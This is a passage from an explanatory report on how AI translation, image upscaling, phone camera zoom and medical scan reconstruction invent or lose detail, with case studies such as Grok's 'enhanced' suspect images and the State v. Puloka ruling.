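Additions made up 68.8% of Qwen3-Max's hallucinations, while text in the wrong language made up 69.2% of GPT-4o-mini's and 66.8% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's. A reader who expects Portuguese and gets Spanish will probably notice, but an added detail in good Portuguese is much harder to catch. Two models with the same overall hallucination rate can therefore pose quite different risks.

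Wu and colleagues then gave the source texts of the 5,435 failures to 17 language models. GPT-4o-mini did best, hallucinating on 33.2% of them, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 33.5% and GPT-4o at 33.6%. Seed-X-PPO, a small ByteDance model, did worst, at 84.0%. The study also gives the highest rate as nearly 58%, which probably excludes Seed-X-PPO.

Every text was in the set because at least one of four models had already failed on it, so GPT-4o-mini's 33.2% means it failed on a third of the texts known to cause trouble. These rates do not support the conclusion that Slator's *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation* drew from them, that even the best models "continue to hallucinate frequently". For ordinary text in these languages, one in 3,000 is the better guide.

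The set is more useful for comparing models. However, two of the three judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were also among the 17 models ranked, which weakens the ranking because a model may miss the kind of error it makes itself. The judges agreed with the linguists on 94% of the additions and on almost all the other hallucinations. But every case in the set had already passed the same three judges, so this agreement does not measure how many hallucinations they miss.

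### Mistranslation in ordinary use

Machine translations get the meaning wrong much more often than they invent content. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), expert linguists marked every error in 600 translations from English into Russian by 14 systems, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. The texts averaged roughly 390 characters, about a short paragraph. The linguists marked an average of 2.34 mistranslated passages and 6.06 fluency problems per text, while every other type of error averaged less than one per text.

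These totals combine the work of two experts, so they may count some errors twice. The texts came from an annual competition for translation systems and may be harder to translate than an ordinary email. The experts also applied a far stricter standard than Wu and colleagues did, so the ratio of the two rates would mean little. Still, a paragraph from a good system probably contains something an expert would correct, though most paragraphs have no hallucinations by Wu and colleagues' standard.

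All 11 languages in the Alibaba study have plenty of training data. The University of Edinburgh says machine translation is often flawless between a few languages, such as English and Spanish, but warns of serious errors between many others. A newer dataset, *HAT*, could help to measure invented content more widely. Chatterjee, Li and colleagues (2026) had professional translators mark hallucinations in 350,959 samples across 38 language pairs.

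### Wikipedia articles with the wrong sources

The Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit, pays people to translate Wikipedia articles using language models and has published more than 1,500 translations. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that volunteer editors found translations with swapped sources or new sentences that had no source. A translated article on the 1879 French Senate election contained new paragraphs based on unrelated material. Ilyas Lebleu, one of the editors, checked the first few translations on a list to avoid picking only bad ones, and found errors in those too.

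Lebleu also found that a draft about the La Bourdonnaye family cited a page of a book that did not mention the family. This is weaker evidence of invention, because the translation may have faithfully reproduced a wrong citation in the French article.

If one translation in 3,000 contained a hallucination, an article of 100 sentences would have about a 3% chance of containing one. Lebleu's spot check suggests a much higher rate for these articles. The translators' methods may explain some of the difference. One set of instructions told them to paste an article's opening section into Gemini or ChatGPT and accept suggestions that made it more readable without changing the meaning. Asking a model to rewrite text gives it more freedom to add things. Wikipedia articles also contain many titles and page numbers, which a model cannot infer from context if it fails to carry them over from the source.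 The volunteer editors also blamed the translators, complaining that many had poor English or did not read through their work.

The association told The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper, that language models produced clearer first drafts than its earlier translation tools. Translators could then spend less time rewriting awkward sentences and more time checking claims against sources. But as with OCR, errors in a clear draft are harder to spot.

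Jonathan Zimmermann, the association's founder, acknowledged the errors to 404 Media and added a step in which a second language model compares each draft with the original. Wikipedia's editors adopted a stricter rule for the association's translators, under which anyone who receives four warnings within six months for content that fails verification will be blocked if it happens again. English-language Wikipedia now bars editors from writing or revising entries with language models, except to translate into English from a language they know well enough to check the result.

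### A false death and a letter to a tribunal

In July 2025 Siddaramaiah, the chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted condolences in Kannada for the actress B. Saroja Devi. Meta's automatic English translation began "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah passed away yesterday", according to Gulf News' *Siddaramaiah ‘passed way’*. The post mentioned both people, and the translation attributed her death to him. The rest of the translation was in broken English, which might have warned a careful reader, but the false statement was clear.

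Meta apologised and said it had fixed the fault. When the BBC checked the post the next day, the translation described the late actress as paying "his last respects". According to The Siasat Daily's *Translation tool incorrectly declares CM Siddaramaiah dead, Meta apologises*, Siddaramaiah also complained that users cannot turn off the translations others see of their posts.

A British asylum case from October 2026 shows how machine output can reach a court unread. In *AA v SOSHD*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) quotes the tribunal's decision. A witness had written a letter in Arabic, and the English version ended with an offer to adapt it "to a formal affidavit format". The appellant's solicitors filed it without removing that sentence, and the judge noticed. The witness then explained that ChatGPT had translated the letter and that a daughter had compared the translation with the Arabic.

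The judge did not find that the translation had changed the meaning. The opposing side argued that the witness's evidence went further than the appellant's own account of their political involvement, but did not argue that the use of ChatGPT weakened the evidence. The letter described the appellant as one of the "distinguished" members of the Muslim Brotherhood. If ChatGPT had strengthened that adjective, the judge would have needed the Arabic original to find out.

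## Photographs enlarged or sharpened with AI

When AI software enlarges a photograph, it adds detail that the camera never recorded. No one can check that detail against the original photograph, whereas someone who knows the source language can check a doubtful translation against the original text.

### Sixty-four pixels for each one recorded

A digital photograph stores a brightness value for each pixel in each of three colour channels. A face measuring 16 by 16 pixels has 256 values per channel. Software that enlarges it to 128 by 128 pixels has to produce 16,384 values per channel, or 64 for each one recorded.

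Suppose the small image was made by averaging each 8 by 8 block of pixels in a larger one. Each pixel in the small image then records only the average of its block. That gives 256 equations for the 16,384 unknown pixel values in the larger image, which leaves 16,128 values free. A block of even grey and a block of black and white stripes with the same average both shrink to the same grey pixel.

Many different images could match the same low-resolution or blurry photograph of a face. Most of them would look like static, and a model trained on photographs rules those out. But many different faces would still match, and the model returns a probable one. A better model makes that face more convincing but does not recover the missing pixel values. Video is less limited because several frames can provide separate measurements of the same object.

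Ordinary enlargement, called interpolation, fills the new pixels using a fixed formula. The nearest-neighbour method copies the closest recorded pixel, which produces visible blocks. The bilinear and bicubic methods blend nearby pixels, which produces blur. None of these formulas contains information about faces, so none can add an eyelash. The blocks or blur also show the viewer how little detail the camera recorded.

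### Realistic or accurate

A model trained only for accuracy would produce blurry pictures. If a small image fits many sharp faces, the guess with the lowest average squared error is the average of those faces, weighted by how probable each one is, and that average is blurry.

If a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), a guess of grey (0.5) is always off by 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25. A random choice between black and white is right half the time and off by 1 otherwise, so its average squared error is 0.5. Grey therefore has the lower average error, even though the pixel in the real photograph is never grey.

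Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that when the degraded image does not determine the original, there is a trade-off between realism and accuracy for any measure of error. They define realism by how hard it is to tell a method's pictures from real photographs, so a program that ignored its input and returned random photographs would be perfectly realistic. For squared error, perfect realism never requires more than twice the smallest achievable error, and in the example it requires exactly twice.

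*Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives a formula for the cost under one common measure of realism:

D(P) = D* + (P* − P)²

D* is the smallest achievable squared error, and P* is how far the blurry pictures with that error are from looking real. P is the same distance for the chosen method's pictures, and lies between P* and 0. Reducing P from P* to P*/2 adds (P*/2)² to the squared error, a quarter of what reducing it to 0 would add, so the last gains in realism reduce accuracy the most.

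The formula describes the best possible methods, so a poor upscaler can still become both more accurate and sharper. The trade-off also matters little to someone enlarging a holiday photograph to hang on a wall, who may prefer sharp detail even if some of it, such as an eyelash, is invented.

### PULSE

Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020) aimed for realism in *PULSE*. Their program searched the faces that an existing image generator, StyleGAN, could produce until it found one that matched the given small image when shrunk. Each search began at a random point, so repeated searches could produce faces of visibly different people that all matched the same small image.

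Forty people rated the quality of faces enlarged from 16 by 16 to 128 by 128 pixels. The table also shows each method's PSNR, a logarithmic measure of how closely its enlarged faces match the original photographs (higher is closer).

| Method | Quality rating (1 to 5) | Closeness to the original (PSNR, decibels) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1.01 | 21.78 |
| Bicubic | 1.34 | 23.40 |
| FSRNet, a network trained for low pixel error | 2.77 | 25.93 |
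| FSRGAN, the same approach with added training for realism | 2.92 | 24.55 |
| PULSE | 3.60 | 22.01 |
| Original photographs | 3.74 | – |

PULSE's faces looked almost as good as real photographs but were further from the originals than the blurry images produced by bicubic enlargement. PULSE's squared error was about 2.5 times FSRNet's, a gap of 3.9 decibels. Menon and colleagues did not consider this a failure, because they were not trying to recover the original face.

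VICE reported a well-known example in which a tool based on PULSE turned a pixelated but recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. People could recognise Obama in the pixelated version because they already knew his face. Menon and colleagues, who developed PULSE, think the bias came mainly from StyleGAN, and they cite a study that classed 72.6% of StyleGAN's generated faces as white. They state in their documentation that PULSE is unsuitable for identifying anyone, and Duke Today (2020) included the same warning when the university announced the method.

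### The Kirk images

On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed the activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University. The next day the FBI published grainy security-camera images of a "person of interest", and users of X asked its chatbot, Grok, to enhance them. According to PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter*, Grok produced pictures of a different person. When one user asked for better quality, Grok returned an image of a man who looked like the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

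DW's *Fact check* (2025) and FOX 13 News' *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect* also compared AI versions with the FBI's images. The differences below come from several of these pictures.

| Detail | FBI images | AI versions |
|---|---|---|
| Left wrist | No watch | A watch |
| Shirt | A US flag and what looks like an eagle | A white patch with random shapes |
| Another person on the stairs | In a light shirt, in front of the suspect | In black trousers, behind the suspect |
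| Shoelaces | Apparently white | Black |

The face was blurry, so its details had to be filled in, but the shirt and the shoelaces were visible. The software had evidently generated new pictures loosely based on the old ones. PULSE requires that the large image shrink back to the small one, and an upscaler that had to meet this condition could hardly have added a watch. A face that meets the condition can still be wrong, though, because PULSE could find many different faces that met it.

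The sheriff's office in Washington County, Utah, posted one of the pictures as a "much clearer image of the suspect", although it carried Grok's watermark. Users shared the post more than 1,000 times. The office later added a warning but did not remove the picture, explaining that government agencies are discouraged from deleting posts.

After Tyler Robinson's arrest on 12 September, some users compared his mugshot with an AI-enhanced picture and decided that the FBI had the wrong person. DW found that the software had created the differences they pointed to in the ears, mouth and shape of the face.

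Users also accused people who had nothing to do with the shooting, but enhancement was not always the cause. CBS News counted ten posts in which Grok misidentified the suspect. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2025) describes another man whom someone had linked to the original, blurry security images during the manhunt. His photograph was still circulating after the arrest, labelled as Robinson.

### A face behind a mask

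On 7 January 2026, a masked immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Users asked Grok to remove the mask in stills from a bystander's video. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) describes versions in which the man smiled or had both hands on his phone, so the software had altered more than the mask.

The name Steve Grove spread with the pictures, but news organisations identified the agent as Jonathan Ross. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that angry users targeted at least two men named Steve Grove, the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune and the owner of a gun shop in Missouri. The shop owner told Tuquero that he had never been to Minnesota. Meta removed his personal Facebook account and rejected his appeal.

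It is unclear whether the invented face led to the name. CP24's *Here’s how AI enhanced photos created fake news surrounding the Minnesota shootings* (2026) says the face contributed to the false identification and cites NPR, but NPR reported that nobody knew where the name had come from. According to Tuquero, the shop owner resembles the invented face, so the picture may have made the accusation more convincing even if the name came from elsewhere.

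Software can invent detail both when it sharpens a small, blurry face and when it removes a mask. In sharpening, the recorded pixels still limit the result, because a face with a very different outline or colouring would not fit them. But the pixels over a masked mouth show cloth and contain almost no information about the mouth underneath, so there is nothing to compare the invented mouth with.

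Users had several reasons to treat upscaling and mask removal as the same thing. They typed both requests into the same chatbot, and both returned equally sharp pictures. The Present Age's *Computer, Enhance*, a commentary, also blames decades of crime dramas in which a technician presses a button and a blurred face becomes clear. It argues that most of the people posting these images wanted to help. After the FBI released doorbell footage in February 2026 of a masked figure at the home of Nancy Guthrie, a missing 84-year-old, one user called Grok's invented face "better than nothing". The commentary is one writer's reading and not a survey, but the confusion also appears in news coverage, where CP24 treats mask removal as an example of upscaling.

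Sharpening an image can also produce false evidence when no one is being unmasked. After federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis on 24 January 2026, an altered image appeared to show him holding a gun, but verified video showed him holding a phone. PolitiFact thinks the image may have come from a request to "enhance" a screenshot. In August 2026 the New York Post published an "enhanced" picture of a gunman in Idaho. Tuquero (2026) found in *Alleged images of In-N-Out gunman Chad Williams have signs of AI manipulation* that the face in the picture did not match a photograph of him.

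Asking another chatbot whether a picture is real is an unreliable check. Google's Gemini can detect an invisible watermark in images made with Google's tools, and it found one in the Pretti image. But when Gizmodo asked about an invented face of the agent in the Good case, made with another company's tool, Gemini said it was probably a real photograph.

### Cosmetic edits by police

In the summer of 2025, an officer in Westbrook, Maine, asked ChatGPT to add the department's badge to a photograph of seized drugs. According to Bangor Daily News (2025), ChatGPT also turned the words "Diablo" and "Suboxone" on the packaging into gibberish, shrank some packages, and removed other items. An ordinary photo editor would have changed only the pixels under the badge.

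Hundreds of people commented on the department's Facebook post, and many noticed the garbled text. Womack reports in *Maine PD apologizes after posting AI-edited drug bust photos on social media* that the department at first denied using AI and suggested that the packaging was foreign. The officer then showed a captain the original photograph, and they saw the differences. Nobody in the department had known that ChatGPT could change the rest of the image. The department apologised, published the original and stopped using AI for social media posts.

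The denial seems to have been an honest mistake. Drug packaging often carries nonsense text, so the altered labels looked plausible to people who knew the subject. The missing items were probably harder to notice, as omissions are in a clinical note.

Police1's *Texas police review AI use after edited mugshot draws scrutiny* reports that officers in League City, Texas, used a design platform with AI features to make a theft suspect's blurry booking photograph clearer, then published the result. The police said they had wanted to fix the picture's quality, not alter the suspect's appearance. But if the software is generative, it makes a blurry face clearer by adding details that the camera did not record, so the result could look less like the suspect or more like someone else. The department is reviewing its use of AI.

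According to Police1, a sheriff's office in Arkansas had a similar problem when a tool that removed clutter from the background of an evidence photograph also changed the evidence shown on the table. None of these departments reported using an altered picture in court, where the original photograph would normally be the evidence.

### State v. Puloka

The best-known court ruling on AI-enhanced video came from a Washington State trial court on 29 March 2024. Prosecutors had charged Joshua Puloka with three murders after a shooting in 2021. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on an iPhone. Puloka's lawyers, who argued self-defence, wanted to show the jury an AI-enhanced version of the video, and the prosecution objected.

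The defence's expert, film-maker Brian Racherbaeumer, had used Topaz Video AI and Adobe Premiere Pro to reduce blur and smooth blocky edges in the video. According to the testimony summarised in CaseBriefsCo's *State v. Puloka*, he had no forensic training, did not know what videos the developers had used to train the AI tool, and agreed that its algorithms were opaque.

Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst, testified for the prosecution that the tool had increased the number of pixels about sixteenfold and changed the shapes and colours of objects. He said it had also removed traces of compression, which analysts use to tell whether a phone stored a frame in full or as changes from other frames.

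Bicubic interpolation would add just as many pixels, so the sixteenfold increase is a weaker objection to Topaz than the source of the new pixels' values. An analyst can reproduce a bicubic enlargement by applying the formula to the source video, and forensic analysts have accepted such methods for decades. Topaz's values, however, depend partly on training videos that neither expert could examine.

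The court applied the Frye test, which requires a new scientific technique to be generally accepted in the relevant scientific community before a jury can see its results. Resch's *When AI Invents the Pixels* explains that the court chose forensic video analysts as that community over commercial video producers. It found that the analysts had not peer-reviewed the tool, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it.

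As a second reason to exclude the video, the court held that the tool used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown", and that the risk of confusing the jury and causing a "trial within a trial" about the software far outweighed any value the video had as evidence. NBC News' *Washington state judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video as evidence* reports that Topaz Labs strongly advises against using its software for forensic or legal work.

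The jury saw the original video and convicted Puloka in May 2024, and the court sentenced him to life without parole. No one can know whether the enhanced version would have changed the verdict.

The objection about reproducibility may weaken as tools improve. If a developer made an upscaler deterministic and published its settings, another analyst could obtain identical output. That output could still be invented, as Whisper's stock phrases are. A court would also need tests on footage where the true details are known, and Resch notes that most consumer tools have never been tested this way for forensic use.

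*Puloka* is a trial-court decision, so other courts do not have to follow it. As of December 2025, Resch had found no published American decision approving generative enhancement of trial video. In February 2026, New York's highest court ruled on whether a party had laid enough foundation for video clips, not on whether software may enhance them (Bond, Schoeneck & King, *New York’s Highest Court Grapples with Video Evidence*). *Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence* (Newman, 2024) reports that leaders of the American Bar Association's litigation section supported *Puloka* but think courts may accept such technology later. Matthewman, a federal magistrate judge, also thinks AI evidence may have legitimate uses if lawyers openly acknowledge it.

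### Enhanced images as leads

A picture too unreliable for a jury might still help an investigation. Detectives follow many tips that turn out to be wrong, and they can look for independent evidence before they arrest anyone. CU Boulder (2025) notes that AI makes poor recordings easier to see and hear. An officer who spots a possible logo on a jacket in an enhanced image can check the source video or look for other footage.

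Police in Goodyear, Arizona, make a similar argument for AI-generated portraits based on witnesses' descriptions. According to *Ariz. Police Department Using Artificial Intelligence-Generated Images to Help Catch Suspects*, they use the portraits only to generate leads, not as grounds for arrest, and witnesses approve each one. But these portraits are based on a witness's memory of the person, whereas an upscaler adds detail based on patterns from photographs of other people, and there may be no witness who can correct an enhanced security image.

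Jim Bueermann, a former police chief, rejected the comparison with police sketches when FOX 13 News asked about the Kirk images. He warned that invented faces waste investigators' time on false tips. They could also discourage a useful tip from someone who recognises the suspect but sees that the popular AI version looks different.

The risk is probably greatest when police run an enhanced face through face recognition software, because the search could return a real person who only resembles the invented face. Investigators could reduce that risk by generating several faces that fit the same image, as PULSE did. If the faces had different noses and jaws, the photograph would give investigators no basis for choosing a suspect by those features.

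If police use an enhanced image only as a lead, it may never appear in the trial evidence. Criminal Legal News warns that police and prosecutors have a reason to play down or omit AI processing, because disclosing it could lead the defence to challenge the identification. Without that disclosure, the defence would have no way to find out that the investigation started from a detail the AI added.

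## Images reconstructed inside phone cameras and medical scanners

Software in phone cameras and medical scanners reconstructs the image before anyone sees it, so there is often no earlier picture to compare it with. By contrast, someone who enhances a photograph with AI usually still has the original.

### Merged frames and generated pixels

When a user zooms in on something distant, many phones take a burst of frames and merge them. The user's hand trembles, so each frame records the object at a slightly different position on the sensor, and together the frames contain more detail than any one of them. The added detail comes from light that reached the camera, though merging can produce errors if the object moves.

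Google uses this method, along with machine learning and several cameras, for zoom of up to 30x on its Pixel phones. The Pixel 10 Pro, released in 2025, also uses a generative model to reach 100x, rebuilding the image "with new, detail-rich pixels". As in upscaling, the model has to invent some of that detail because the sensor recorded too little to determine it.

### The blurred moon

In March 2023, a Reddit user called ibreakphotos tested whether a Samsung phone was adding detail to pictures of the Moon. BGR's *Samsung Accused Of Faking Galaxy S23 Ultra's Amazing Moon Photos* reports that the user shrank a sharp photograph of the Moon to 170 by 170 pixels, blurred it until no detail remained, and displayed it on a monitor in a dark room. A Galaxy S23 Ultra, zoomed in from across the room, then produced a detailed picture of the lunar surface. Merging frames could not have produced this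 detail, because none of the frames contained any craters.

Samsung denied overlaying an image on the Moon, according to Android Authority's *Do Galaxy phones take fake Moon photos?* (2023). MobileSyrup summarises Samsung as saying that, at 25x zoom or more, a "detail enhancement engine" makes the picture clearer once the camera software recognises the Moon. Samsung's account is compatible with the Reddit test, since a network trained on pictures of the Moon could add craters without pasting in any one picture.

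The test is hard to reproduce. Laptop Mag's *Are the Samsung Galaxy S23 Ultra's incredible Moon shots fake?* reports that its writer and more than half a dozen colleagues tried it with the same image and got, at best, a slightly less blurry one. Tom's Guide's *Samsung responds to fake moon photo accusations* also reports a failed attempt, and suggests that the software versions differed or that Samsung had switched the processing off. It is therefore unclear how often the phone added this much detail, but Samsung's account confirms that when the phone recognised the Moon, it processed it differently from other objects.

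The Moon is an unusually easy subject for a prior because it always shows Earth nearly the same face. A model could put craters in the right places on a photograph of the real Moon even if the camera had not recorded them. However, Tom's Guide's *I captured these 100x Pro Res Zoom photos* later compared a Pixel 10 Pro XL picture of the Moon with one from a telescope and found the phone's craters convincing but not entirely accurate.

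### Generative zoom on Pixel phones

The Pixel 10 Pro's zoom uses a diffusion model, a type of generative model that learns to turn noise into realistic images. Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action* describes a version that needs only one step and runs on the phone. According to *The newest Pixels put generative AI right inside the camera*, an early version took about a minute per photograph, and Google's engineers cut that to four or five seconds.

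If the software detects a person, it enhances only the rest of the picture. Android Authority showed why with a different diffusion upscaler, which, like PULSE, turned the same small face into slightly different people.

The phone displays a tag on the processed photograph and adds content credentials (provenance metadata). It saves the original alongside the new version so the user can compare them. This is a useful but limited safeguard, because the original is too blurry to show which added details are correct.

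Excluding people also doesn't prevent errors in other subjects. One Android Authority sample shows a passenger jet with very thin wings and an engine attached to neither wing. PhoneArena reports a user's complaint that the zoom produced text unrelated to the text in the original photograph.

The Pixel 11 Pro extended the zoom range to 120x in August 2026. *The Pixel 11 Pro's 120x zoom is ridiculous* (Bhutani, 2026) describes a week of testing. In good light, the zoom made the lettering on a building across a large park readable, but it also added a faint pattern to the building's plain window panes. In dim light, it turned the text on a can and a road sign into gibberish.

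The gibberish was obvious, but Bhutani had to inspect the actual doorway to rule out the window pattern. A user who zooms in because they can't get closer can't check the image this way.

Opinions of the feature are divided. *Pixel 11 Pro Owners Are Roasting Its AI Pro Zoom Feature* (Kellen, 2026) reported owners' complaints within weeks of the launch. But in a reader poll in *Thinking of buying the base Pixel 11?* (Simons, 2026), 41% of 115 voters chose the zoom as the Pro feature they would most like on the standard model. Neither the complaints nor the poll measures how often the zoom invents something.

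### How a faster MRI scan leaves a gap

An MRI scanner measures the strength of many wave patterns in the signal from the body, from broad bands to fine ripples, and software adds these patterns together to form the image. The scanner collects the measurements, known as k-space data, in lines at a fixed rate, so the main way to shorten a scan is to collect fewer lines. A scan with fourfold acceleration collects a quarter of them.

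If the software treated the missing measurements as zero, the image would be blurred or contain ghostly copies of the anatomy. Older methods fill the gap by combining signals from several receiver coils or by assuming that images have a simple structure. A learned model fills it using patterns from other patients' complete scans.

Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, describe the problem mathematically. In simplified notation:

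y = Hx + n

Here x is the true image, H is the scanner's measuring process, n is noise and y is the recorded data. If a change z to the image satisfies Hz = 0, then H(x + z) = Hx, so the scanner records the same data with or without the change. All such changes make up the null space of H, and Bhadra and colleagues call them "invisible" to the imaging system.

Suppose a scanner recorded only the sum of two pixels, and the sum was 10. The pixels could be 5 and 5, or 2 and 8. The two images differ by +3 in one pixel and −3 in the other, which adds up to zero, so we can't tell from the sum which image is right.

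A hallucinated structure is a feature that looks like real anatomy but that the measurements neither require nor support. Measurements require a feature if every image that fits them contains it, and they support a feature if they make it more likely than it was before the scan. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* adds the condition that the feature must differ from the true image, so a correct guess, such as a correctly placed lunar crater, would not count. Research on scanners also treats the removal of a real structure as hallucination, because hiding a tumour can do as much harm as inventing one.

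### The 2020 fastMRI challenge

The best-known early evidence comes from a competition run by researchers at Facebook and New York University. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) describes how the organisers removed most of the data from complete brain scans and had teams reconstruct the images. Six radiologists then compared the leading entries with images made from the complete data.

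At fourfold acceleration, the radiologists often saw little difference in how well the leading entries showed disease. But one entry showed a false blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had distorted the signal. At eightfold acceleration, another showed a bright line that resembled a fluid-filled cleft. A third, tested on a scanner brand absent from the training data, showed a false vessel or sulcus (a groove in the brain's surface). Some models also made an abnormality look like normal anatomy.

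Several radiologists considered none of the eightfold images acceptable. The images with hallucinations still scored high on SSIM, a standard measure of similarity to the correct image. The score did not show whether a particular vessel was real, but it was useful for ranking whole entries, since the radiologists' favourite also had the highest SSIM in 16 of 18 cases.

### Measuring hallucination since 2025

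Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration developed a more local test, described in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). Software divides an image into patches and compares each one with the same patch from a complete scan. It flags a patch if the two stop matching at a level of detail that the reconstruction should have preserved. The researchers calibrated the test on one child's brain scan and applied it to four others.

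| Reconstruction method | Share of measurements used | Patches flagged, out of 196 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | Nearly all | 2 (1.0%) |
| Standard formula | Half | 22 (11.2%) |
| Standard formula | A third | 60 (30.6%) |
| U-Net, a learned model | A third | 43 (21.9%) |
| PLS-TV, an older method with a hand-written prior | A third | 42 (21.4%) |

The U-Net had fewer flagged patches than the standard formula did with the same data, so using it was better than leaving the gap unfilled. But it did not make up for the missing measurements, since the formula had about half as many flagged patches when it could use half the data. The U-Net was also trained on adults' scans, which probably made children's brains harder for it to reconstruct.

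The test also flags blurring and lost detail, so these figures don't measure how often anatomy was invented, and they come from only four scans. In a separate experiment on CT images of one patient, the test flagged 37% to 39% of patches enlarged by bicubic interpolation, which cannot invent an organ. It flagged only 3.7% to 6.5% of patches from the learned upscaler, but some of the upscaler's errors were more deceptive. It turned one loop of bowel into two and made fat look like air, which radiologists look for in places where it should not be.

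A clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a Siemens product, found a much higher figure, with new artifacts in 84.8% of the accelerated sequences. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) cites this as evidence that hallucinations are not rare, but an artifact can be any false feature, including one that a radiologist easily recognises. The clinical study also rated image quality as good or fair in 94.5% of cases. However, some artifacts in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, and other images from the same examinations were needed to rule it out.

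*The Current Status of AI-accelerated MRI Techniques in Clinical Use* (Haller et al., 2025) describes hallucinations as "probably rare" at the speeds recommended for clinics, where commercial tools typically allow twofold to fourfold acceleration. That may well be right, but the evidence is limited. Of the 93 studies of commercial tools it reviewed, only 29% clearly included a dedicated analysis of small lesions, which are the easiest to lose.

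Average scores cannot fill this gap, because they may barely change when a small lesion is erased. In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (2026), Mai, Pham and colleagues calculated the effect of erasing a stroke of 100 cubic millimetres, about the size of a cube with 4.6-millimetre sides. Under their assumptions, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of the whole scan changes by only about 0.03 decibels, equivalent to a 0.7% change in average squared error. Of the 263 studies they reviewed, only 18 recorded both a score of this kind and a human reader's assessment of the same data. The review relied on abstracts and index terms, so the true number could be higher.

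Even studies with radiologists do not always test for missed disease. In *Accelerating Stroke MRI with Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2026), two neuroradiologists compared standard scans with versions reconstructed by a diffusion model from half the data, without knowing which was which. One assessed 80 patients and rated the accelerated images better on several measures, including sharpness and artifacts. The other assessed 21 and found no significant difference except in noise, where the standard scans did better. These results are encouraging for twofold acceleration, but the reported ratings cover only image quality and don't show whether a radiologist would miss strokes on the accelerated images.

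### Checking an image against the raw measurements

Scanner software can check a finished image against the scanner's measurements, a kind of check that most other conversion tools lack. The software has a model of how the scanner turns a body into measurements, so it can calculate from the image what the scanner would have recorded and compare that with the real data. If the two differ by more than noise can explain, the image is wrong. A translation tool has no comparable formula for recovering the exact source sentence from a translation.

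*Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography* (2026) applies this idea to CT, which builds an image from X-ray measurements taken at many angles. The researchers generated several reconstructions with a diffusion model and flagged those that were statistically inconsistent with the measurements. The reconstructions that passed were significantly closer to the true images.

An image can pass the check and still be wrong, because the check cannot detect errors in the null space. In the two-pixel example, the pairs (5, 5) and (2, 8) both pass perfectly. *HalluGen* (2025) shows that wrong but realistic images can also pass. Its software deliberately creates plausible false structures, some that conflict with the measurements and some that are consistent with them.

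Iagaru and colleagues tested what details could be lost in the null space of an MRI scan with eightfold acceleration. They added blood vessels to one brain image, removed some from another, and added a pineal cyst (a fluid-filled sac deep in the brain) to a third, keeping only the part of each change that would barely affect the measurements. The altered images still looked realistic. When they ran a learned model on the measurements from each original and its altered version, the two reconstructions were nearly identical, so the model would have missed the cyst in a patient who had one.

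The check is still worth running. When the researchers in the same experiment tried to add a larger mass, much of it would have shown up in the measurements, so a model could not have invented that mass without failing the check. Requiring images to match the raw data therefore limits how large a hallucination can be, and the limit gets tighter as the scanner records more data.

Developers can also build the consistency check into the reconstruction itself. *DM4CT* (2026), a comparison of diffusion models for CT, found that methods that enforced consistency more strictly took less of the image from the null space. Siemens's Zeller writes in *Helpful Hints for Using Deep Learning Image Reconstruction* that Deep Resolve Boost also has such a constraint, but the clinical study found new artifacts in most of its accelerated sequences. Zeller also warns that the product smooths regions that would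 otherwise be very noisy, which can mislead radiologists.

Radiologists do not always know that a model has altered an image. Haller et al. point out that this may not be clear when the tool is built into the scanner. Other tools work on the image after the scanner has reconstructed it, so a radiologist can compare the enhanced and unenhanced versions to see what the tool changed, though the unenhanced version may be noisy or lack fine detail because of the shorter scan.

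A more direct remedy is to measure again where the reconstruction is uncertain. *Multi-Source Static CT with Adaptive Fluence Modulation* (2025) proposes this for head scans and tests it in simulation. The scanner first uses 10% of the X-ray exposure, and a generative model produces many images that fit the data. The scanner then directs more X-rays to the areas where those images differ. This would help with details that vary between the images, but not with an error that appears in all of them.

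### Shorter scans and lower doses

Slow scans carry their own risks, because patients who are in pain or confused may not be able to lie still, and movement blurs the image. Shorter scans also reduce waiting lists. In *Deep-learning-accelerated T1-MPRAGE MRI for quantification and visual grading of cerebral volume*, a study of people with memory loss, a deep-learning method cut one brain sequence from 5 minutes 12 seconds to 2 minutes 11 seconds and recorded finer detail. *Insights into Accelerated MRI Protocols for Pediatric Brain Assessment in Emergency Cases* describes fast techniques that can produce several types of brain image in one or two minutes, which could matter a great deal for an injured child.

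In CT, recording less data also reduces patients' exposure to X-rays. Taking fewer views or using a weaker beam lowers the dose, but the software then has to fill in more of the image. MRI does not use X-rays, so recording less data mainly saves time and money and makes the scan more comfortable.

How much acceleration is acceptable depends on what the doctor is looking for. Haller et al. show a brain scan shortened from 3 minutes 38 seconds to 45 seconds, on which several small lesions are harder to see. They also cite a study in which five of 94 brain metastases (tumours that had spread from elsewhere) were missed on accelerated images, though its scanning protocol was unusual. Missing a tiny metastasis could change the treatment of a patient with no known metastases, but it may change little for a patient who already has several.

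## Autocomplete that supplies the writer's words and code

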